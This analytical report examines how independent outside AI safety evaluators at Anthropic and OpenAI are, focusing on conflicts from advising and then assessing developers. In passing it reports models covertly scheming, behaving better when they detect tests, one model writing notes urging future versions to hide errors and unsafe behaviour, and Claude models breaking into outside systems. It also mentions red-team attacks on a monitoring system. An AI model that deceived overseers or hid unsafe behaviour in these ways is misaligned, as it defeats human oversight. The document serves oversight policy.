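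Apollo Research argues that a third party can close this gap by examining the sensitive material and publishing only its conclusion. The outside reviewer can then use internal reviews as evidence. For its review of an earlier risk report, METR (2025) received an unredacted draft of the Alignment Stress-Testing team's review. It also asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions the argument depended on, although it couldn't publish the answers. In 2026 METR again received a draft of the team's review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. This makes good use of people who know the systems, as long as the outside reviewer also looks for problems the internal team didn't think of.

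### The resident bank examiner

Regulators keep some examiners permanently inside the largest banks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited this practice as a precedent when he proposed that all leading developers host embedded evaluators. A month later Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff and repeated the comparison, but admitted it was imperfect, as Clubic reported.

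The comparison with bank supervision fits well on presence and access. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators send people to work inside it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the same reason for embedding METR: to narrow the gap between what the company and its evaluators know about its systems. METR's team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. It can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Even with these limits, the team could notice a faulty update in the update's first week, which an annual auditor couldn't.

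The comparison with bank supervision is much weaker when it comes to power. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, told CNBC that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded evaluators can investigate and report. Hill thinks that if developers choose the evaluators, control what they see and are free to ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department, which a company can set up on its own.

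A bank also doesn't invite its examiners. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff will know this. Anthropic later announced METR's terms, which gave METR freedom to publish but no legal power. Revoking METR's access would now embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection. But embarrassment is a weak deterrent when a company most wants its evaluators gone, such as just before it releases a profitable model that they consider unsafe.

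Staffing levels differ too. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted by Global Security Mag, points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, whose members rotate. Six people reading everything a developer's risk staff produce would have little time to run their own tests. Rotation limits how friendly examiners become with the bank, but it is hard to copy in a field with so few qualified people.

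Bank supervision doesn't guarantee safety either. Hill acknowledges that examiners have failed to prevent major bank failures, and that critics have often accused them afterwards of being too close to the banks. Examiners' powers can also shrink. Under a new US rule, they can act on a weakness only if it is likely to cause material financial harm, not just if it plausibly could, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren described in FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*. Warren wants the regulators to withdraw the rule. Still, the regulators wrote it, and neither the bank nor the examiner on site could choose the threshold, whereas at an AI developer the company writes the threshold and the embedded evaluator may have suggested it.

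Embedded evaluators can publish more of their findings than US bank examiners can. Examiners' reports are confidential, whereas METR can publish its assessments with limited redactions. Examiners can work in secret partly because they can compel a bank to change, and because a separate external auditor reports publicly on its accounts. They also tell banks what to fix and then check the repairs, so they review the results of their own instructions. This is tolerated in banking because nobody treats the examination as the audit. An embedded evaluator that recommends targets and follows up on them would be doing a similar job, and the developer would still need an auditor that had no part in that work.

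## Which AI evaluators have both advised developers and assessed them?

METR and Apollo Research have both advised developers and assessed them. METR helped originate the idea behind Anthropic's safety framework and has since reviewed five of Anthropic's arguments about the risks its models pose. Apollo worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme (work covertly against their developer), and in November 2026 it announced that it would send a team into OpenAI to check whether the company's models scheme. Two other evaluators have different ties to developers. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mostly advice, and Accenture is a business partner of Anthropic, which also pays it as an evaluator.

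No public evidence shows that any of the four proposed a numerical limit and later certified that a developer had met it, as the evaluator in the monitoring example did. METR and Apollo influenced less specific things, such as the form of a policy or the design of a test. The self-review threat is therefore smaller than in the example, but harder for outsiders to notice.

### METR and responsible scaling policies

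METR began as ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit led by the researcher Paul Christiano. Beth Barnes, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, ran the team, which became a separate organisation in 2023, according to *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, a profile by the Argentine news site El Destape.

In September 2023 ARC Evals, now called METR, published a post that set out the basic components of a responsible scaling policy, an early kind of safety framework, and called such policies promising for reducing catastrophic risks. Anthropic published its own policy that month and thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly on testing whether models can act autonomously. ARC Evals therefore influenced the form of Anthropic's policy and some of the testing behind it, but Anthropic adopted the thresholds itself and has revised them since. METR's public list of its work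 includes no comments on drafts of developers' later policies, though a developer could have asked for comments privately.

METR has also advised OpenAI. In October 2025 it published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a pair of models anyone can download, along with OpenAI's response. Such disclosure is useful because anyone who reads a later METR assessment of similar experiments can check which parts METR had suggested.

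### Five reviews of Anthropic's arguments

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial report released in October 2025, describes itself as practice for duties that the company's scaling policy might later impose. METR reviewed it and has reviewed all or part of four more Anthropic reports. Some of these concern misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.

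| METR's review | What Anthropic had argued | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage | Low | Opus 4 might reason towards bad ends without the tests showing it |
| March 2026 | The same, for Opus 4.6 | Low | A model that notices a test may behave better during it |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | Very low | Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this |
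| October 2026 | Misalignment is unlikely to lead to catastrophe | Low, as a best guess | The report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Models from July 2026 pose little risk through automated research | Low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold |

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), shows how much an assessor's comments can change what it assesses. METR disclosed that an earlier version of the review had listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Anthropic had fixed many of the original issues by revising its report. For example, METR recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the evidence it was withholding about how much more capable its newer models were. Anthropic added a passage on this,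 and METR judged that the remaining redactions were appropriate. These changes improved the published report, but they also meant that METR was partly assessing its own suggestions.

METR (2026) handled this better in March, when it published one review of Anthropic's report as first written and another that allowed for expected changes. It did the same in May. Readers could then see what METR thought before its advice had any effect. METR broadly agreed that the risk was low, according to a summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

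METR was harsher in May. Anthropic had surveyed its own staff about how they used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the broad questions and the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. In its updated review, METR still found the support inadequate. Because METR relied on its own tests, any flaw in them would have affected the verdict unless someone else had checked them.

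In October, Jurkovic and colleagues wrote a fairly light review for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. They accepted that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A METR employee had found a hole in that monitoring seven months earlier, so METR's earlier work on the system evidently hadn't made its review lenient.

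The two reports of November 2026 were the most intensive. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust, which makes METR's independence matter more.

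The finding about the threshold is in the companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't giving an official position, went further and wrote that a threshold in Anthropic's policy for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating its threshold for automated research as crossed. Mowshowitz disputed that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, though he noted that METR's speed-up estimate was for a different internal model.

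METR may have had a small part in moving Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In May, METR objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI could speed up research well before fully automating it. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold. If METR's objection helped prompt that change, METR was judging models in November against a threshold it had helped to move. It found against Anthropic on whether the models had crossed the threshold, but it would be least independent in judging whether the threshold was in the right place.

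### What a critical review is worth as evidence

In all five reviews, METR criticised Anthropic's case but agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would have agreed each time if the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is roughly what METR thought, but a compliant reviewer might also include a few criticisms to make its endorsement more believable.

Serious criticism is stronger evidence that a reviewer is independent when a compliant reviewer would be less likely to publish it. Suppose a customer thinks a reviewer is equally likely to be compliant or independent, and that an independent reviewer would publish serious criticism 80% of the time. If a compliant reviewer would do so 40% of the time, such criticism raises the customer's confidence that the reviewer is independent from 50% to 67%. If a compliant reviewer would do so only 10% of the time, confidence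 rises to 89%.

Saying that a model has plausibly crossed a safety threshold harms the developer more than objecting to a survey does, because crossing is supposed to have consequences. The November reports also came at an awkward time, since Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that month, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. A reviewer that only wanted to keep its client happy would probably have waited or been vaguer.

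An evaluator's criticism can also be biased. METR relies on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Donors who fund research on catastrophic risks from AI may be more interested in an evaluator that finds such risks. This wouldn't make METR's findings wrong, but an evaluator that is independent of the developer can still have a reason to lean toward criticism.

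A reviewer that criticises a developer shows that it is willing to offend the developer, but not that it is willing to find fault with its own earlier advice. For METR, better evidence would be an admission that its 2023 ideas about scaling policies had worked badly, or that one of its own tests had misled it. The closest example is *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), which criticises METR's line of work and was written in a personal capacity by someone who does that work. Cotra worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly check.

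### The dispute over METR's ties

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, although it does use the companies' models for free. This policy answers part of the criticism, but Sacks's point was about ties between people, and the policy doesn't cover friendships, marriages or shared employers.

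METR has several publicly documented ties to AI developers. Its staff includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that Holden Karnofsky then helped run, recommended grants of about $1.5 million to ARC in 2022, when METR was still a team inside it. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. He later joined the company and was one of the four people who wrote the 2025 report that METR reviewed first.

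*Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, cites a New York Post claim that Christiano and Dario Amodei once shared a house. It also objects that some METR staff came from the University of Oxford, which has little to do with whether they can judge Anthropic fairly.

Gyges praises METR for disclosing its social ties but argues that it would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR would have to do so only if it gave the work to the people who have those ties. Accounting rules about personal relationships mostly exclude the individual, and exclude the whole firm only in more serious cases. An organisation with fifty people and ten friendships that create conflicts of interest could therefore staff an audit properly, as long as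 it knew about the friendships and had enough other people with the right skills.

METR has ties to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Cotra, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). IESBA's code would keep an accountant off the audit of a company whose board included the accountant's spouse. METR could meet that standard by keeping Cotra away from its work on OpenAI. Ties to several rival developers probably make METR less likely to favour one of them, but they don't reduce the risk that it shares assumptions common to all of them.

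Mother Jones also reports that some critics worry less about METR's friendships than about its reliance on Anthropic's cooperation. An evaluator without those friendships would rely on that cooperation just as much.

### METR's next assessments

METR's embedded team at Anthropic, which started in October 2026, will probably face the self-review problem more often than METR's report reviewers have. Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one so far in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This should help the six evaluators find problems, but colleagues also ask one another for advice. An evaluator who advises Anthropic staff in November on whether a limit is strict enough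 may have to assess that limit in March. METR keeps the team's work separate from that of colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but this doesn't address advice the team itself gives Anthropic.

METR is also investigating four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the fourth while gathering transcripts to share with METR, then widened its search to about 481 million. Having to share evidence with an outsider seems to have made Anthropic search more thoroughly.

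The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, a model whose risks METR had accepted as low in March and again in May. Those reviews were about catastrophic risks, so the incident doesn't contradict their conclusions. But if the investigation showed that the reviews should have looked for this behaviour, METR would have to report a flaw in its own work.

METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that METR would set its own priorities within the agreed access. None of METR's published advice to OpenAI appears to concern this training run.

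In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to another monitor assessment. Checking whether OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities reported in October is ordinary follow-up, and METR is well placed to do it. It is harder to determine whether the monitor would catch attacks that nobody tried in October. If the same two people design the attacks again, they will probably miss many of the attacks they missed before.

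METR's wider influence on assessment methods is harder to separate from its own assessments. METR tried out a way of assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If developers start to organise their own risk reports around this approach, METR will find those reports easy to follow and may be slow to notice what the approach leaves out.

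### Apollo Research and scheming

Apollo's new assessment covers the same subject as its joint work with OpenAI. In 2025 OpenAI trained some of its models to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before acting, and Apollo stress-tested the results. They reported that covert actions by one model, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test unlike those in its training. But the models often recognised that they were being tested and behaved better when they did, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

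In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo as one of four outside assessors. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months, within agreed limits on what they can see and publish. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's control.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out subversion.
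3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone would be able to detect it.

Apollo Research disclosed its earlier work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which says the pilot builds on that work and links to the papers. Apollo presented the work as a foundation for the pilot, which is fair, because few other organisations know as much about scheming. An accountant would also have listed the earlier work as a possible self-review threat and explained why it was acceptable.

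The threat to Apollo's independence is smallest for the claim about internal use, because whether a model tried to disable a monitor in August is mostly a question of fact, and Apollo's earlier work did not affect the answer. The threat is larger for the claim about training. If OpenAI still uses a later version of the 2025 method, Apollo will be assessing whether training it helped refine has produced models that behave well or models that hide their behaviour better.

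The claim about strong tests raises a different problem, because someone has to decide what counts as strong. Apollo has written many of the tests in this field, so it may well judge OpenAI's tests by how closely they resemble its own. An evaluator could also make the claim pass or fail by how it defines "strong", as with "unlikely" in the risk-report example. Apollo also has a commercial interest in the claim about detection because it offers a monitoring product called Watcher, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias its judgment.

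Apollo's earlier findings suggest that it won't simply defend the joint work. Its other research with OpenAI found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured their grader's preferences over the instructions of users or OpenAI's leadership. That finding makes the claim about training harder to accept. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

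Apollo may therefore start out inclined to reject the claim about training, but also to trust the methods it used to reach that view. When Apollo publishes its two planned reports, readers could check this by seeing whether it used any tests or definitions that it hadn't already used with OpenAI.

### Goodfire and Transluce at OpenAI

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, is another of OpenAI's four assessors. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to help monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for the findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and expects them to use the results to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

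Goodfire's work for OpenAI is what accountants would call consulting, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. It may do more for safety than a formal verdict would. But OpenAI lists Goodfire alongside evaluators who will report to the public, and a hurried reader may assume all four are auditors. If OpenAI later asked Goodfire to vouch for a model whose training it had helped debug, Goodfire would be reviewing its own work.

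Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it still has a financial reason to stay on good terms with a client that might buy it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and the last of the four, is not reported to have advised OpenAI on the tests it will examine. Starting in early December 2026, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce disclosed in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, that OpenAI covers the computing costs, and that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for conflicts of interest.

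Even this arrangement could lead to self-review by next year. Transluce will share its insights with OpenAI as well as the public, and the two plan a fuller assessment of the same kind of tests in early 2027. By then OpenAI may have rewritten some of those tests on Transluce's advice. Transluce could limit the problem by listing its recommendations in the first report, so that outsiders can identify the tests it influenced.

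### Accenture and Anthropic

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic began as a sales partnership. Anthropic first announced a collaboration with Accenture and Amazon that would train more than 1,400 Accenture engineers to use its models. In December 2025, it announced a much larger arrangement, with a joint business group and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). These are commercial ties, and neither company has announced that Accenture advised Anthropic on a safety threshold or any other target.

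In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking Anthropic's models to find flaws. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, although it says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

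Accenture therefore has little of its own advice to defend, but it has a lot of business to lose. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for some common business use, Accenture would have to explain this to the clients it was recommending Claude to. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) points out that Accenture made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days before its December deal with Anthropic, so it may be less tied to Anthropic than this suggests. If Claude failed an evaluation, Accenture could sell clients a rival's model, but it would still have an interest in persuading them that AI in general is safe to adopt.

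On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter about embedded evaluators. They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern such an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment to it should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business, while METR appears to meet all three. None of the conditions concerns earlier advice, so an evaluator could write a developer's threshold for free, certify that the developer meets it, and still satisfy the letter's minimum.

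## Which safeguards protect AI evaluations, and what does each one leave open?

Most safeguards that evaluators and developers have adopted or proposed protect the evaluator's income, its access to the developer's systems or its freedom to publish. An evaluator with all of these protections could still judge a target it recommended. The table lists the main safeguards, the threats to independence each one reduces, and what each would do about an evaluator that had proposed the monitor's limit of one missed attack in a hundred.

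| Safeguard | Threats it reduces | Effect on earlier advice about a target |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on equity, other business and payment that depends on findings | Self-interest, advocacy | None |
| Pooled funding | Self-interest, intimidation | None, unless whoever runs the pool checks for past advice |
| Rights to see evidence and publish | Intimidation | None |
| Disclosure of earlier advice | Self-review, but only by warning readers | Readers learn which judgements were the evaluator's own |
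| Firewalls | Self-review, familiarity | Some, if they keep the advisers off the audit |
| Cooling-off periods | Familiarity, self-interest | Little, because the target can outlast the period |
| Methods registered in advance | Self-review | Stops the evaluator reinterpreting the target once it has results |
| Secret tests | None of the five, but they protect the measurement | None, and earlier advice makes secrecy harder |
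| A second evaluator for adequacy | Self-review | Strong |
| Criteria set by an outside body | Self-review, advocacy | Strong, if the evaluator didn't write them there |
| Accreditation | Whichever its rules cover | Depends on the rules |

### Payment and ownership

In its October 2026 update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

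A cap on income from any one client is harder to apply. Under the 10% limit for US rating agencies, an evaluator funded entirely by fees would need at least eleven clients, and there are hardly that many companies building the most capable models, let alone hiring outsiders to examine them. It would have to find other income, from donors or from customers such as banks and hospitals. A cap would also not cover payment in kind, such as the free tokens (the units in which companies measure model use) that METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

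### Pooled funding

In a pooled system, developers or governments pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out the awkwardness of paying Accenture directly while calling for pooled or government money.

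Money shouldn't be the main obstacle. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year. If five developers each contributed a tenth of that, they would create a pool of $100 million a year, more than the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months.

Running the pool is harder. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a finding can stop paying, and developers acting together could leave the pool without money. If developers sit on its board, they choose evaluators collectively instead of one by one, which is better but still doesn't make the evaluators independent. Government money replaces commercial pressure with political pressure, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of both. The pool also needs time to pick an evaluator, and developers often release models on short notice.

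The Gujarat trial assigned auditors at random, but random assignment needs enough competent candidates. Suppose only three organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and two of them have advised the developer on its biological threshold. A random draw would pick one of the advisers two times in three. Keeping a record of past advice would make it possible to exclude them, but the audit would then depend on the third organisation being available, competent and willing.

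Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* takes Germany's TÜV organisations as its model. These grew out of associations that boiler owners formed in the nineteenth century to have their boilers inspected. The plan argues that AI needs trusted inspectors before its first disaster. But boiler inspectors could learn fairly quickly which limits were too lax, because boilers burst. A threshold for AI sabotage could be wrong for years without anyone finding out, so a TÜV for AI would have less to learn from.

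### AEF-1 and the missing question

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It bars the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose its conflicts of interest. Evaluators complete its checklist for each evaluation. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters.

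In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard is full of loopholes. One checklist question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who finished a consulting job for the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Medical and scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

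Bak-Coleman gives real cases. One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, but METR still answered "No" to the employment question. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, then later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o's behaviour around mental health. A former OpenAI employee worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the AEF-1 checklist for that report doesn't mention the earlier job.

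The standard's wording partly supports this criticism. However, AEF-1 also requires that "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." Recent consulting for the developer surely counts as a potential conflict, so an evaluator that didn't disclose it would breach the standard even if its checklist answers showed no problems. The better-supported part of Bak-Coleman's criticism is that no specific question would reveal the consulting. The METR job talks are known because METR disclosed them, in the same set of disclosures that Bak-Coleman cites. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and readers who skim the answers will see a "No".

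The consulting case also shows why the subject of the advice matters. The researcher advised on persuasion, which is related to how a model treats vulnerable users but isn't the same subject. Gramling and colleagues found leniency only where auditors judged the thing they had advised on, so this researcher's conflict was probably mild. Someone who had told OpenAI what rate of harmful replies to tolerate, and then judged whether GPT-4o's rate was tolerable, would have had a much worse conflict but given the same answer on the checklist.

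Most of this gap would close if evaluators were also asked whether they, or anyone on their team, had recommended a target, definition or test on which the evaluation relies. A useful answer would include the date, the recommendation and whether the developer adopted it. Answering would take almost no effort unless the advice was given under a confidentiality agreement, in which case the evaluator would need the developer's permission. An evaluator that can't get permission could at least disclose that it gave advice on the subject. Disclosure lets readers discount the verdict and helps a second evaluator decide what to check, but it doesn't make the first evaluator any less attached to its own recommendation.

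Bak-Coleman's other main complaint is that AEF-1 can't deal with evaluators' hope of future access. No disclosure question could fix this, because nearly every evaluator hopes the developer will invite it back, so readers would learn almost nothing from the answers. The remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, as a pool would, or to settle access in advance for several assessments.

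A smaller gap is that AEF-1 doesn't stop a competitor of the developer from controlling the evaluator, although the evaluator must disclose any equity the competitor holds. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If it does, the bias would presumably be against OpenAI, which would be unfair to OpenAI but wouldn't endanger the public the way a lenient verdict might.

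After Bak-Coleman's first post on the subject, people involved in the Forum pointed to AEF-1 in reply. The second post appeared on 3 December 2026, and the Forum doesn't appear to have answered it yet. The Forum could reasonably say that AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions and that stricter rules might leave too few evaluators, but that wouldn't explain why AEF-1 leaves out past consulting, since asking evaluators about it excludes nobody.

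The Forum's test of evaluator independence has an independence problem of its own, because evaluators wrote it. NPR noted that the Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce. Bak-Coleman found that about a third of AEF-1's 39 references were to its contributors' own work and that it didn't draw on the large literature about conflicts of interest. People who know AI evaluation well were the obvious choice to write the standard, but someone else should probably check it.

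### The September 2026 letter

The open letter that Geoffrey Hinton and others signed, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), names AEF-1 as one example of the terms it wants but goes further. Besides the limits on ownership, business ties and payment, the signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. They want developers to:

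- embed several organisations, and let them publish where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff
- let evaluators communicate with the board without filtering, and limit redactions to a fixed period and a short list of reasons
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, when their conclusions are unflattering
- give them the access of a highly privileged employee, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff

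Earlier advice on a target could count among the "potential conflicts of interest", but the signatories didn't mention it. The condition about embedding several organisations would do more to address self-review, though its stated purpose is to bring in different viewpoints and expertise. If two evaluators work on the same risk and can publish their disagreements, one can say that the other's threshold is too lax. When each evaluator has its own risk area, as the developers have mostly arranged so far, no other evaluator is in a position to make that criticism.

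The letter has no enforcement mechanism. Its protection against retaliation would also be hard to apply when a developer doesn't renew an evaluator's access, because the developer can say it wanted someone with a different speciality.

### What METR and Apollo agreed to

The two most detailed sets of public terms are METR's with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI. The table draws on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), UA.News and Mowshowitz, who quotes Apollo's own account.

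| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What the team can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to four agreed claims, for particular models and periods |
| Whom it can talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
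| Who decides to publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, which will publish two reports |
| What the developer can remove | Narrowly defined material, and METR can dispute each redaction in public | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR has the terms of the top tier in a three-tier system that Anthropic is still developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Third-tier evaluators have access like an employee's and much the same publication rights as those in the second tier.

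SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. That is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also means that any expansion depends on the company SecureBio is reviewing, which is the sort of pressure Bak-Coleman had in mind. SecureBio may well ignore that pressure, but readers of the review should know about it.

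The terms improved through negotiation. Reuters reported that both companies, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits and redactions.

Even good redaction terms limit what evaluators can report. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates in its November report on Anthropic's research speed. According to Boston 25 News, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

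An unusual condition in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI prevents Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team dropped a test because a model kept failing it. Apollo can look for the test's records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing, it can ask OpenAI to attest that the test existed. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what the engineer said.

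The condition protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, and an auditor should want corroboration anyway. But it also gives OpenAI influence over which remarks become evidence, and a request for attestation could reveal who had talked. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but said it falls short of the "employee-level access" Sam Altman promised in September.

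All of these terms govern what evaluators can see and say. None of them covers what the evaluators had already recommended.

### Firewalls and cooling-off periods

METR already had procedures to support the information barrier between its embedded team and colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six confidentiality levels that staff mark on documents and chat channels, central control over who joins a channel, and separate silos for sensitive projects. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews.

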